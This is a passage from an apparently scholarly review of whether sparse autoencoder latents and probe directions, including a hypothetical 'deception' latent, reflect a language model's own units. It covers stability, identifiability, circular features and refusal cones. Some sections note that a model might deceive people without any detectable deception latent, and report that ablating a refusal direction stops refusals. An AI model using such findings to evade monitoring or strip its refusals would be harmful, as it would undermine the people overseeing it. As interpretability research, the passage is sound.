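Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual latents on a larger scale. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 and varied only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs.

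This figure looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different models and different criteria. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports results under each criterion separately. The looser criterion, which Gerasimov and colleagues used, requires only that the other SAE have a similar decoder direction. The stricter one also requires the encoder vectors to match. A latent's encoder determines which texts activate it.

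Latents also varied widely around this average. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of each kind from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result on to the rest of GPT-2. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Deleting the unstable latents still made little difference to the reconstruction and only a modest difference to GPT-2's predictions, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage.

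The labels of unstable latents also contained the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (39% versus 11%) and the word "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%). Unstable latents thus tend to respond to spelling and punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to how words are used. A latent for deception would probably be stable, but checking this requires retraining the SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are not simply noise. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the unstable latents of one SAE together spanned much the same subspace as those of another. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining certain directions, such as a plane through the origin. They showed how this can happen with artificial data generated from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered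 the other 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane up differently.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example. The subspace of the unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the 768 available. A subspace that large would contain about 60% of the squared length of a random direction by chance, so some overlap between runs is expected. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way. If many do, different SAEs are giving different descriptions of one structure in the model rather than finding several rival representations. The model might then have a single representation of a concept that no individual latent captures, but this depends on whether concepts can have more than one dimension.

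Stability also depends on the SAE's design. The figures below are for the same layer of GPT-2 and the same number of latents.

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical Top-k (one dictionary trained for several values of $k$) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
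| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k, $k = 32$ | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k, $k = 64$ | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Instability almost disappears in SAEs trained with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, but these SAEs explain less of the variance in the activations. Longer training does not remove instability from Top-k SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained them on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

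### The amount of training data

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and performs on standard tests. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can do well on these measures before its latents stabilize. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million.

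After 25 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference but the latents were not. One design tested on Gemma 2 2B was a variant of Top-k that applies the limit to a batch of tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, only 2% of its latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For an SAE with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

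In a looser comparison, a latent counts as matched if its encoder and decoder pick the same partner in the reference SAE, even when the similarity is low. After 5 million tokens, 67% of the first design's latents already matched in this sense. But a latent and its partner can represent unrelated things. In one moderately similar pair, the first latent responded to medical topics such as cancer and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

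Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the seed, so their figures do not measure seed stability. In two of their three example pairs, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random values. If so, changing the seed as well would probably lower the figures further.

They also prove that, as the amount of data grows, SAEs trained on less data converge to the same latents as the reference. But the proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one dictionary is best, ignoring the order of its latents. The second assumption is at issue in premise 3.

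### When retraining must give the same latents

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when that assumption holds. They call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data from the same source would give nearly the same decoder directions and activation values. They ignore differences in the order of the latents and the sign of their directions.

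Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still assign different activation values to the same input. Suppose a dictionary contains directions for "blue", "square" and the compound "blue square". An encoder can perfectly reconstruct the activation for a blue square from the first two or from the third alone. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different latents. A "deception" latent could therefore have the same decoder direction in every run but activate on different texts in each.

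Their positive result depends on four conditions. The SAEs must reconstruct activations accurately. No two latents can always be active together, and some pairs of inputs must have exactly one active latent in common. When latents are active together, their strengths must vary enough to fill out a region, which rules out the fixed proportions in the blue-square example.

The remaining condition is that latents must point in sufficiently different directions. Take any two inputs and consider all the latents that are active on at least one of them. Let $z$ be any list of coefficients for these latents, with zeros for all the others. For some small $\delta$, the combined vector must have nearly the same length as the list:

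$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

The dictionary with "blue", "square" and "blue square" violates this condition if all three latents are in use. With coefficients of $1$, $1$ and $-\sqrt{2}$, the three directions add up to a vector of length zero, although the squared length of the list of coefficients is 4.

If two SAEs meet all four conditions, their dictionaries and activation values can differ only by limited amounts that shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. This guarantees consistency between runs, but not that the latents found in both runs are units of the network. Nelson and colleagues point out, however, that an SAE cannot reliably find the true units if its results vary between runs.

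Nelson and colleagues also changed the SAE's design to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty for directions that are too similar, and used a multi-step encoder. On artificial data with random directions, the full version was almost perfectly stable. Matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.999, and on a typical input, 99.7% of the latents that were active in either SAE were active in both.

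The results were much weaker on a real language model, Pythia-160M. These two figures were 0.80 and 38% for the full version, slightly worse than the 0.81 and 40% of an ordinary Top-k SAE. The best version, whose only change was to allow negative activations, reached 0.87 and 63%. The full version had the lowest reconstruction error, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that training settles on different solutions in different runs. The theorem gives conditions under which an SAE would be identifiable, but no SAE in the study came close to identifiability on real activations.

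### The case for atomic features

SAEs that disagree might each find a different part of one canonical set of units, so their disagreement does not prove that no such set exists. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg develop this argument mathematically in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that each of a model's representations is a sum of at most $K$ directions, called atoms, from a large fixed set. They also assume that no small group of atoms is nearly redundant, and that texts combine the atoms in every way and with freely varying strengths.

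If these assumptions hold, no other dictionary can rebuild all the representations exactly while using fewer than $K$ directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer directions in total would sometimes need at least $2K$ at once. In this sense, the atoms are the only efficient dictionary. In the blue-square example, nine compounds can rebuild every activation only because the strengths never vary, so the example doesn't contradict this result.

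The theory also predicts that a small SAE will find the most common atoms, and that larger SAEs will find those plus rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The highest figure for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, was 15%.

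Peng and colleagues also found that a general latent can return after it has split. With 512 latents, a general latent for the letter A caught 96% of the test items that began with "ab" and 88% of those that began with "ap". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent caught only 24% and 34%, because separate latents for "ab" and "ap" caught those items instead. A general latent for A was easier to find again in the largest SAEs. The dip in coverage between the smallest and largest SAEs disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents ($k$) as the largest ones, so feature splitting may be partly a result of setting $k$ too low.

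These findings weaken the claim that larger SAEs only produce ever finer fragments. But only about 2,900 directions persisted, roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, and more common latents were more likely to persist, so the findings show little about rarer concepts. The tests also used embedding models rather than the activations inside a chat model. A latent's persistence supports the theory but does not show that the latent is an atom, because a compound whose parts always occur together could persist just as well.

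### Whether stable latents deserve the claim

A defender of the identification claim can drop it for the dictionary as a whole and keep it for the stable latents, which reappear when the SAE is retrained. Leask and colleagues showed that a dictionary can be incomplete and contain compound latents, but this does not refute a claim about one particular latent. If the "deception" latent reappears in 95 retrained SAEs, it is not an accident of the starting values. On GPT-2, stable latents also carried most of the information the model needed for its predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues assembled new SAEs from the most stable latents of many runs, and these explained nearly as much variance as the originals.

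This is a reasonable standard for choosing which latents to study, and a developer who wants to monitor a model should prefer a stable latent. It also removes one source of rivals, as premise 3 requires, but it leaves rivals from SAEs of other sizes or designs and from representations at other sites.

The standard for a match is also lenient, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. The earlier probe direction that mixed deception with persuasion was 39 degrees from the deception axis, a cosine similarity of 0.78, so latents along these two directions would count as the same. A latent could therefore count as reappearing in every run even if it mixed deception with persuasion in half of them.

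A stricter threshold would fix this, but even perfect stability would not show that a latent is indivisible. In the blue-square example, every training run that finds the best solution learns the same nine compounds, even if the network uses colour and shape separately. Because every decoder direction has length one, the total activation needed to rebuild $x$ exactly is at least the length of $x$, and it equals that length only if every active latent points exactly along $x$. With nine latents available for nine possible activations, the lowest penalty therefore requires one latent for each combination of colour and shape.

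Results from real SAEs also suggest that a design that makes latents stable can encourage compounds. Leask and colleagues found compounds in GPT-2 SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the simplest design with such a penalty was the most stable. However, the two studies used different layers, and neither tested whether the "Einstein" latent reappears.

To discourage compound latents, *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalizes the SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE can rebuild from a few parts. This should produce latents that are harder to decompose. But the loss rewards that property, so finding it in the trained SAE is only weak evidence about the network.

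To find out whether the "deception" latent is a unit for the model, researchers would have to intervene on its possible parts. One part might represent that a statement is false, and another that the speaker wants the listener to believe it. Suppose removing the first part changes the model's answer about whether the car was in an accident but not its answer about what the dealer wants the customer to believe, and removing the second does the reverse. The latent would then combine two things that the model handles separately, however many times it reappeared.

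## Whether a concept is a single direction

A latent adds one direction to the reconstruction, and a linear probe for a yes-or-no property yields one direction. Neither method can return a plane or a curve, so both have premise 4 built in, that a concept takes the form of one direction, and this is false for some concepts.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption that a concept is a single direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, popularised by *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which holds that networks represent features as directions. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally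 Linear*, point out that the hypothesis has usually included a further claim, that an activation is a sparse sum of such directions, like an SAE's reconstruction. If the sum leaves nothing out, a complete list of the directions would describe everything the network represents at that site.

The claim about the deception latent doesn't need the strong form, but the weak form isn't enough to support it, because deception may not be one of the concepts that are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues also object in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. They recommend testing one feature at a time and specifying the model, the site and the set of texts.

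Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. If we write each property as $+1$ or $-1$, a piece's colour is the product of "belongs to the player about to move" and "black is about to move". No weighted sum of these two numbers reproduces their product, so a linear probe for colour can fail even when the network represents both factors linearly.

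Some knowledge may have no linear form. Lee and colleagues describe experiments that tested whether a linear map could turn a model's activation for a subject into its activation for a related object. This worked for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. A linear map tended to work when the two names often occurred together in the training data.

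### Smith's argument against the strong form

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the weak form is well supported and the strong form probably false. He distinguishes the strong form from monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction stands for something people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would completely describe a model, and researchers could check its safety by going through the catalogue.

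Monosemanticity can fail even if the network computes only with directions. A program that repeats a step several times keeps a counter, and the counter's value makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. If a network had a direction for such a variable, the texts that activate it might have nothing in common that a labeller could name.

Smith's argument against the strong form draws on Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, as a formula in a spreadsheet does, and tacitly if it only behaves in accordance with the rule. If a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, the player still has to choose a move on that mental board, and a second mental board would only postpone the problem. At some point the player must respond in the right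 way without consulting another picture. A network could therefore know how knights move without having a direction for that rule.

The chess program AlphaZero is a larger example of the same possibility. If it selects one move over another because a search many moves deep led to better positions, it may have no component that represents that reason. Smith doubts that language models contain a literal search like this, and uses the example only to prove that tacit computation is possible.

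Deception might be tacit too. A model could mislead people through many separate habits, each specific to a situation, just as animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal. Researchers could then inspect every latent and find none for deception in a model that regularly deceives. Failing to find a deception latent therefore doesn't prove that a model is honest, though this doesn't count against a particular direction that researchers have already found and tested.

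A commenter on the post doubted that existing methods could tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves directions people cannot interpret. Smith agreed that these two cases are hard to separate experimentally. He added that stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that a good enough SAE will converge on one set of true features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The persistent directions that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found in 2026 are some evidence for such convergence, but these directions made up only a small part of the largest dictionary.

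Another commenter gave a theoretical reason to expect concepts to be directions. If a layer has to make a yes-or-no decision, there is a boundary between the two answers and a direction perpendicular to it. Concepts that combine with others without forcing a decision could occupy more dimensions. Smith replied that the question was empirical, and that the best reason to believe in linear representations is that researchers have found so many. If the commenter is right, exceptions are more likely among concepts that have many values and don't require a single decision.

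### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. With the days numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day $j$ is the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right)$$

Latents cannot have negative activations, so an SAE that uses two perpendicular axes needs four latents, one for each end of each axis. To rebuild a point at angle $\theta$, their activations must add up to $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$. The average over the full circle is

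$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\bigl(|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|\bigr)\,d\theta = \frac{4}{\pi} \approx 1.27$$

Rotating the axes doesn't change this average, so the sparsity penalty doesn't favour any pair of axes. For the seven days alone, the average varies slightly, between 1.268 and 1.276, but seven pairs of axes share the lowest value.

An SAE could also use four latents that don't lie on perpendicular axes, one each for Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, and rebuild each of the other days from its two neighbours. Those other three days would each need a total activation of 1.60, which makes the average over the week 1.26. Rotating the pattern to a different set of four days gives the same average, so chance would decide which days get a latent. With seven latents, one for each day, the total activation for each day falls to 1, the lowest possible for a vector of length 1.

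| Dictionary | Average total activation | Days on which one latent is active |
|---|---:|---|
| Four latents on two perpendicular axes | 1.27 | About half the week |
| Four latents on four of the days | 1.26 | Two or three neighbouring days |
| Seven latents | 1.00 | One day |

All three dictionaries reconstruct each day of the week perfectly. For the same model, the dictionary's size and random starting values determine whether a researcher finds a latent for Tuesday, a latent for the first half of the week, or something in between.

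A probe would not reveal the circle, because a threshold between Tuesday's projection on its own direction (1) and its neighbours' projections (0.62) identifies Tuesday perfectly. But if researchers steer by adding the Tuesday direction to the activation for Friday, the sum points midway between Wednesday and Thursday and has less than half the normal length. To change Friday into Tuesday, they have to replace the activation's position in the plane.

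### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues found circles like this in real models. They grouped the latents of GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and examined the shape of the result. In one cluster, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other clusters showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

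To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of a weekday and a duration from one to seven days. A second set had 144 prompts about months. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly even though it has the circles, which makes it another case of a model carrying information that it fails to use for a task.

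For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a plane in which the days lay on a circle. They then moved the activation for one day to the position of another and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation for that day. In Mistral, they also tried positions all over the plane and found that the answer depended on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards the next day in Mistral, as one would expect if the circle represents time.

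This is strong evidence that position on the circle is enough to determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the models rely only on the circle in ordinary use, because the intervention removed other information they might have used.

The plane could also come from the SAE. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving a day's representation within the weekday cluster's plane raised the new answer's raw score above the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted for the purpose. When the researchers applied both planes to layer 6, the cluster's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. Together, the cluster's latents captured something that carried over between layers, although no single latent represents the circle.

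*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that Chris Olah of Anthropic responded to such findings by noting that multi-dimensional features are still mathematically linear. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles lie in ordinary linear subspaces. A broader linear hypothesis can therefore still hold, but premise 4 fails for these features because a plane is not a single direction. It is less clear how often premise 4 fails, because Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

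### Latents that divide up a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives more examples. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or the surface of a ball. The researchers wrote template sentences that varied one quantity at a time, such as temperature, age or colour, and examined the activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations formed curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together. Colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as another dimension. Gradually moving an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's answer probabilities smoothly, so the shape affected its behaviour.

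Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways for an SAE to represent a manifold:

- In global capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. It has no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, and the same group serves every point.
- In tiling, each latent covers one region. The seven weekday latents are an extreme case, because no two are ever active together.
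- In dilution, many redundant latents with overlapping regions are active at once, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, an SAE with 512 latents came closest to global capture when about four latents were active at a time. With many more active, it diluted the manifolds.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations, using 500 million tokens of text, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs were in the diluted regime. Rebuilding a manifold took far more latents than it had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that were active on every tenth year, according to its final digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Each latent might get a sensible label, but no single label would show that the model arranges the years in order.

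Dilution could also help explain why SAEs retrained with different seeds learn different latents, since they may divide the same curve differently. The weekday calculation shows how this can happen, but not how much it contributes to the instability of real SAEs.

Recovering the manifold from the latents is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues took the three latents most relevant to each of colours, days and temperature and tried to sort them back into their groups. Sorting by similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to form clusters, failed to separate the groups. Sorting by which latents are active together worked much better, because latents for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions but still exclude one another in a regular way. Bhalla and colleagues regard such sorting as a workaround until methods designed to find manifolds exist.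 They also admit that calling these shapes manifolds is partly a hope, as nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

### Refusal directions and cones

A chat model either refuses a request or doesn't, so refusal looks like a better candidate for a single direction than days or temperatures, which have many values. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction does control refusal. They found it by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. Ablating this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

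Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead. They started with a random direction and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and ablating it prevented them without changing the answers to harmless requests. Ablating these directions lowered scores on a truthfulness test by about 40% less, on average, than ablating the difference of means, so the difference of means had evidently affected more than refusal.

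They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of all the combinations

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $n$ perpendicular directions $b_i$, leaving out the zero vector. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones with up to five dimensions in which sampled directions controlled refusal. The effect weakened as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models.

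A cone of directions that cause refusals is only limited evidence against a single direction. Suppose the later layers respond only to the projection on one direction $w$, and four perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with $w$. Adding any vector in their cone to an activation increases its projection on $w$, so every direction in this four-dimensional cone causes refusals even though the model responds only to $w$. Ablation is more informative because, if an activation points along $w$, ablating one of the four directions removes only a quarter of its projection on $w$, which may be too little to prevent a refusal.

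Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether different refusal directions work independently. They found that perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Ablating either the difference of means or a refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers. They therefore required that ablating one direction leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer, and trained directions to approximate this. Several such directions affected refusal far more than random ones did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together prevented more refusals, and ablating four or more prevented more than ablating the difference of means.

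This makes it hard to call any one of them "the" refusal direction. But the researchers caution that training all the directions towards the same target responses may limit how distinct they are.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of refusal across languages, suggests that refusal has fewer dimensions. It fitted cones to activations rather than to the effects of interventions, and measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along each direction. The separation fell steeply after the first direction, and by the third dimension the smallest separation in the cone was close to zero in all three models. The two results are compatible, because a model can respond to interventions along directions in which its activations hardly vary on ordinary requests. The number of dimensions therefore depends on whether researchers count the directions that control refusal or those that detect it.

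### Whether the concept is the subspace

A defender of the identification claim can accept all this and say that the concept is a subspace, with a single direction as the simplest case. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis in this form. The proposal fits the weekday example well, because the plane stays the same however an SAE divides it. It resembles structural realism, the view in philosophy of science that successive theories describe the world's structure correctly even when they differ about the objects in it.

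But if a plane contains all the information about the day of the week, so does every larger subspace that includes the plane, up to the whole activation space. The concept would have to be the smallest subspace that contains all the relevant information, and it is often unclear which information is relevant. In GPT-2's weekday cluster, the circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions of second- and third-greatest variation. The first component corresponded to a kind of intensity, which determined the circle's radius. Whether the concept has two dimensions or three depends on whether intensity is part of it.

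Interventions don't automatically settle whether a concept is a single direction. Distributed alignment search learns which subspace to swap between two runs of a model. Lee and colleagues note that the researcher must choose the number of dimensions in advance. A search for a two-dimensional subspace will return one whether or not the concept has two dimensions.

A subspace also includes points that don't represent anything. The centre of the weekday plane is equally far from every day. Reversing a direction in a refusal cone gives another direction in the same subspace, but one that should suppress refusal. The circle and the cone are therefore more accurate descriptions than the subspaces that contain them.

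Deciding whether a subspace holds one concept or several is equally hard. Engels and colleagues propose a statistical test. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might be. Otherwise they count it as one feature. The weekday circle cannot be split either way, because knowing one coordinate of a day narrows down the other, and no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points.

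But the test's result depends on the texts. In the earlier example, a model represented deception and persuasion on perpendicular axes, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$. If the texts are balanced, the two values are independent and the plane splits into deception and persuasion. It also splits along the diagonals into "both or neither" and "one without the other", because the four possible points are the corners of a square and each lies on exactly one diagonal. If the two properties have a correlation of 0.8, only the diagonal split passes the test, because the values are no longer independent. The plane is reducible in both cases, but the test doesn't identify the two concepts. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't use interventions.

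A better criterion is whether later computation needs the coordinates together. One way to add a duration to a day is to rotate the day's point by a corresponding angle $\varphi$, which gives the new first coordinate

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

This depends on both old coordinates, so the plane works as a unit for a model that adds days in this way. A different task might need only one direction in the same plane. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, and both have a projection of 0.90 on the direction midway between them, while no other day exceeds 0.22. A later layer could use that direction to detect weekends and ignore the rest of the plane. The plane would then contain both a one-dimensional representation of the weekend and a two-dimensional representation of the day of the week.

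For the deception latent, researchers could patch activations between matched stories, first along the latent's direction alone and then in subspaces that add one dimension at a time. They would use some stories to choose the extra dimensions and others to measure their effect, then compare that effect with the effect of adding random dimensions. If the extra dimensions made no difference, researchers could reasonably treat deception as a single direction in that model and for that task. If the extra dimensions helped, researchers could change them separately, as in the earlier test for parts of the latent, to see whether the subspace holds one concept or several.

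## Whether the object belongs to the model or to the method

An SAE trained on any network's activations returns a dictionary, and a probe trained on any set of labels returns a direction. Neither result alone shows that the network had such a unit before researchers looked for it. Premise 5 is that the deception latent belongs to the chat model and not to the method used to find it. The main argument for this premise comes from an older debate about whether the unobservable objects in scientific theories exist.

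### The no-miracles argument

Physicists cannot see electrons, but theories about electrons make accurate predictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. It is more reasonable to conclude that they are approximately true and that electrons exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this argument to neural networks. They treat a trained network as a kind of theory because it compresses data and accurately predicts new data. They argue that its success would be miraculous if its internal structure bore no relation to the world. From this they infer that the network contains an "ur-explanation", their name for the ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

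Their second step is about the explanations researchers propose. Suppose an explanation accurately predicts the relevant information in the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests for representation. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation. They give the example of an account of how a network does modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, which may meet this standard.

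Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open what form a network's features take, so they don't claim that SAE latents are real. But a defender of the identification claim can argue for this in a similar way:

- Explanations that cite latents succeed.
- Their success would be surprising if the latents were not parts of the model's own computation.
- So the latents probably are parts of the model's own computation.

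Probability theory shows what the argument needs. Let $R$ mean that a latent belongs to the model, and let $S$ mean that it succeeds in some test. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\neg R \mid S)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)} \times \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \neg R)}$$

The last fraction is large if latents that belong to the model are much more likely to pass the test than other latents are. Even then, the conclusion depends on how common such latents are. Suppose 1% of latents belong to the model, 95% of those pass the test, and 5% of the others do. A latent that passes then has only a 16% chance of belonging to the model. Ignoring how common such latents are would be a base-rate fallacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an early probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument contains this fallacy, and they refer readers to a later version that avoids it.

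Nobody knows $P(R)$ for latents, but researchers can study the other two quantities. Benchmarks measure how often latents succeed, and control experiments estimate how often they would succeed anyway.

### Performance against simpler methods

Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence for the first step of the argument, because the SAE is trained directly to achieve it. Successful steering, which is not part of the training objective, is better evidence.

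Results from 2025 were disappointing by this standard. On AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites this alongside other negative results. It also cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of sparse probing, in which researchers train a probe on only a few latents, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

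An SAE's latents could be the model's own units even if a simpler method outperforms the SAE. The SAE trains without labels, so one would expect it to do worse than a difference of means at detecting or steering a property that researchers have already labelled.

But these results weaken the no-miracles argument, which starts from the premise of extraordinary success. They also allow an opponent to use the argument against the latent. If a difference of means detects and controls deception better than the latent does, the argument favours the difference of means as the model's representation of deception.

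### Good scores without the right units

With artificial data, researchers know the true units, so they can check directly whether an SAE could succeed without finding them. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

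When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of them. With one of these, the batch variant of Top-k (BatchTopK), only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth design, an ordinary Top-k SAE, found 99.9% of the directions.

In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The Top-k SAE found 43% of the directions, and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

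These activations were probably more crowded than real ones. They had 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B typically used 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. However, the true directions were recoverable in the first experiment, since the Top-k SAE scored almost perfectly, and the other designs explained much of the variance without recovering them.

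Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark whose artificial properties are correlated. With 20 active latents, the Top-k SAE again came closest to the true directions, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.64. The other designs scored only 0.31 to 0.44 while explaining 77% to 84% of the variance.

### Partly random SAEs

Nobody knows the true units of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could not learn properly. They kept some of the SAE's weights at or near their random starting values and trained the rest:

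- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder vectors, so chance largely determines which texts activate a latent. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can learn new directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

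The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe trained on the single most useful latent for each concept; guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
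| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

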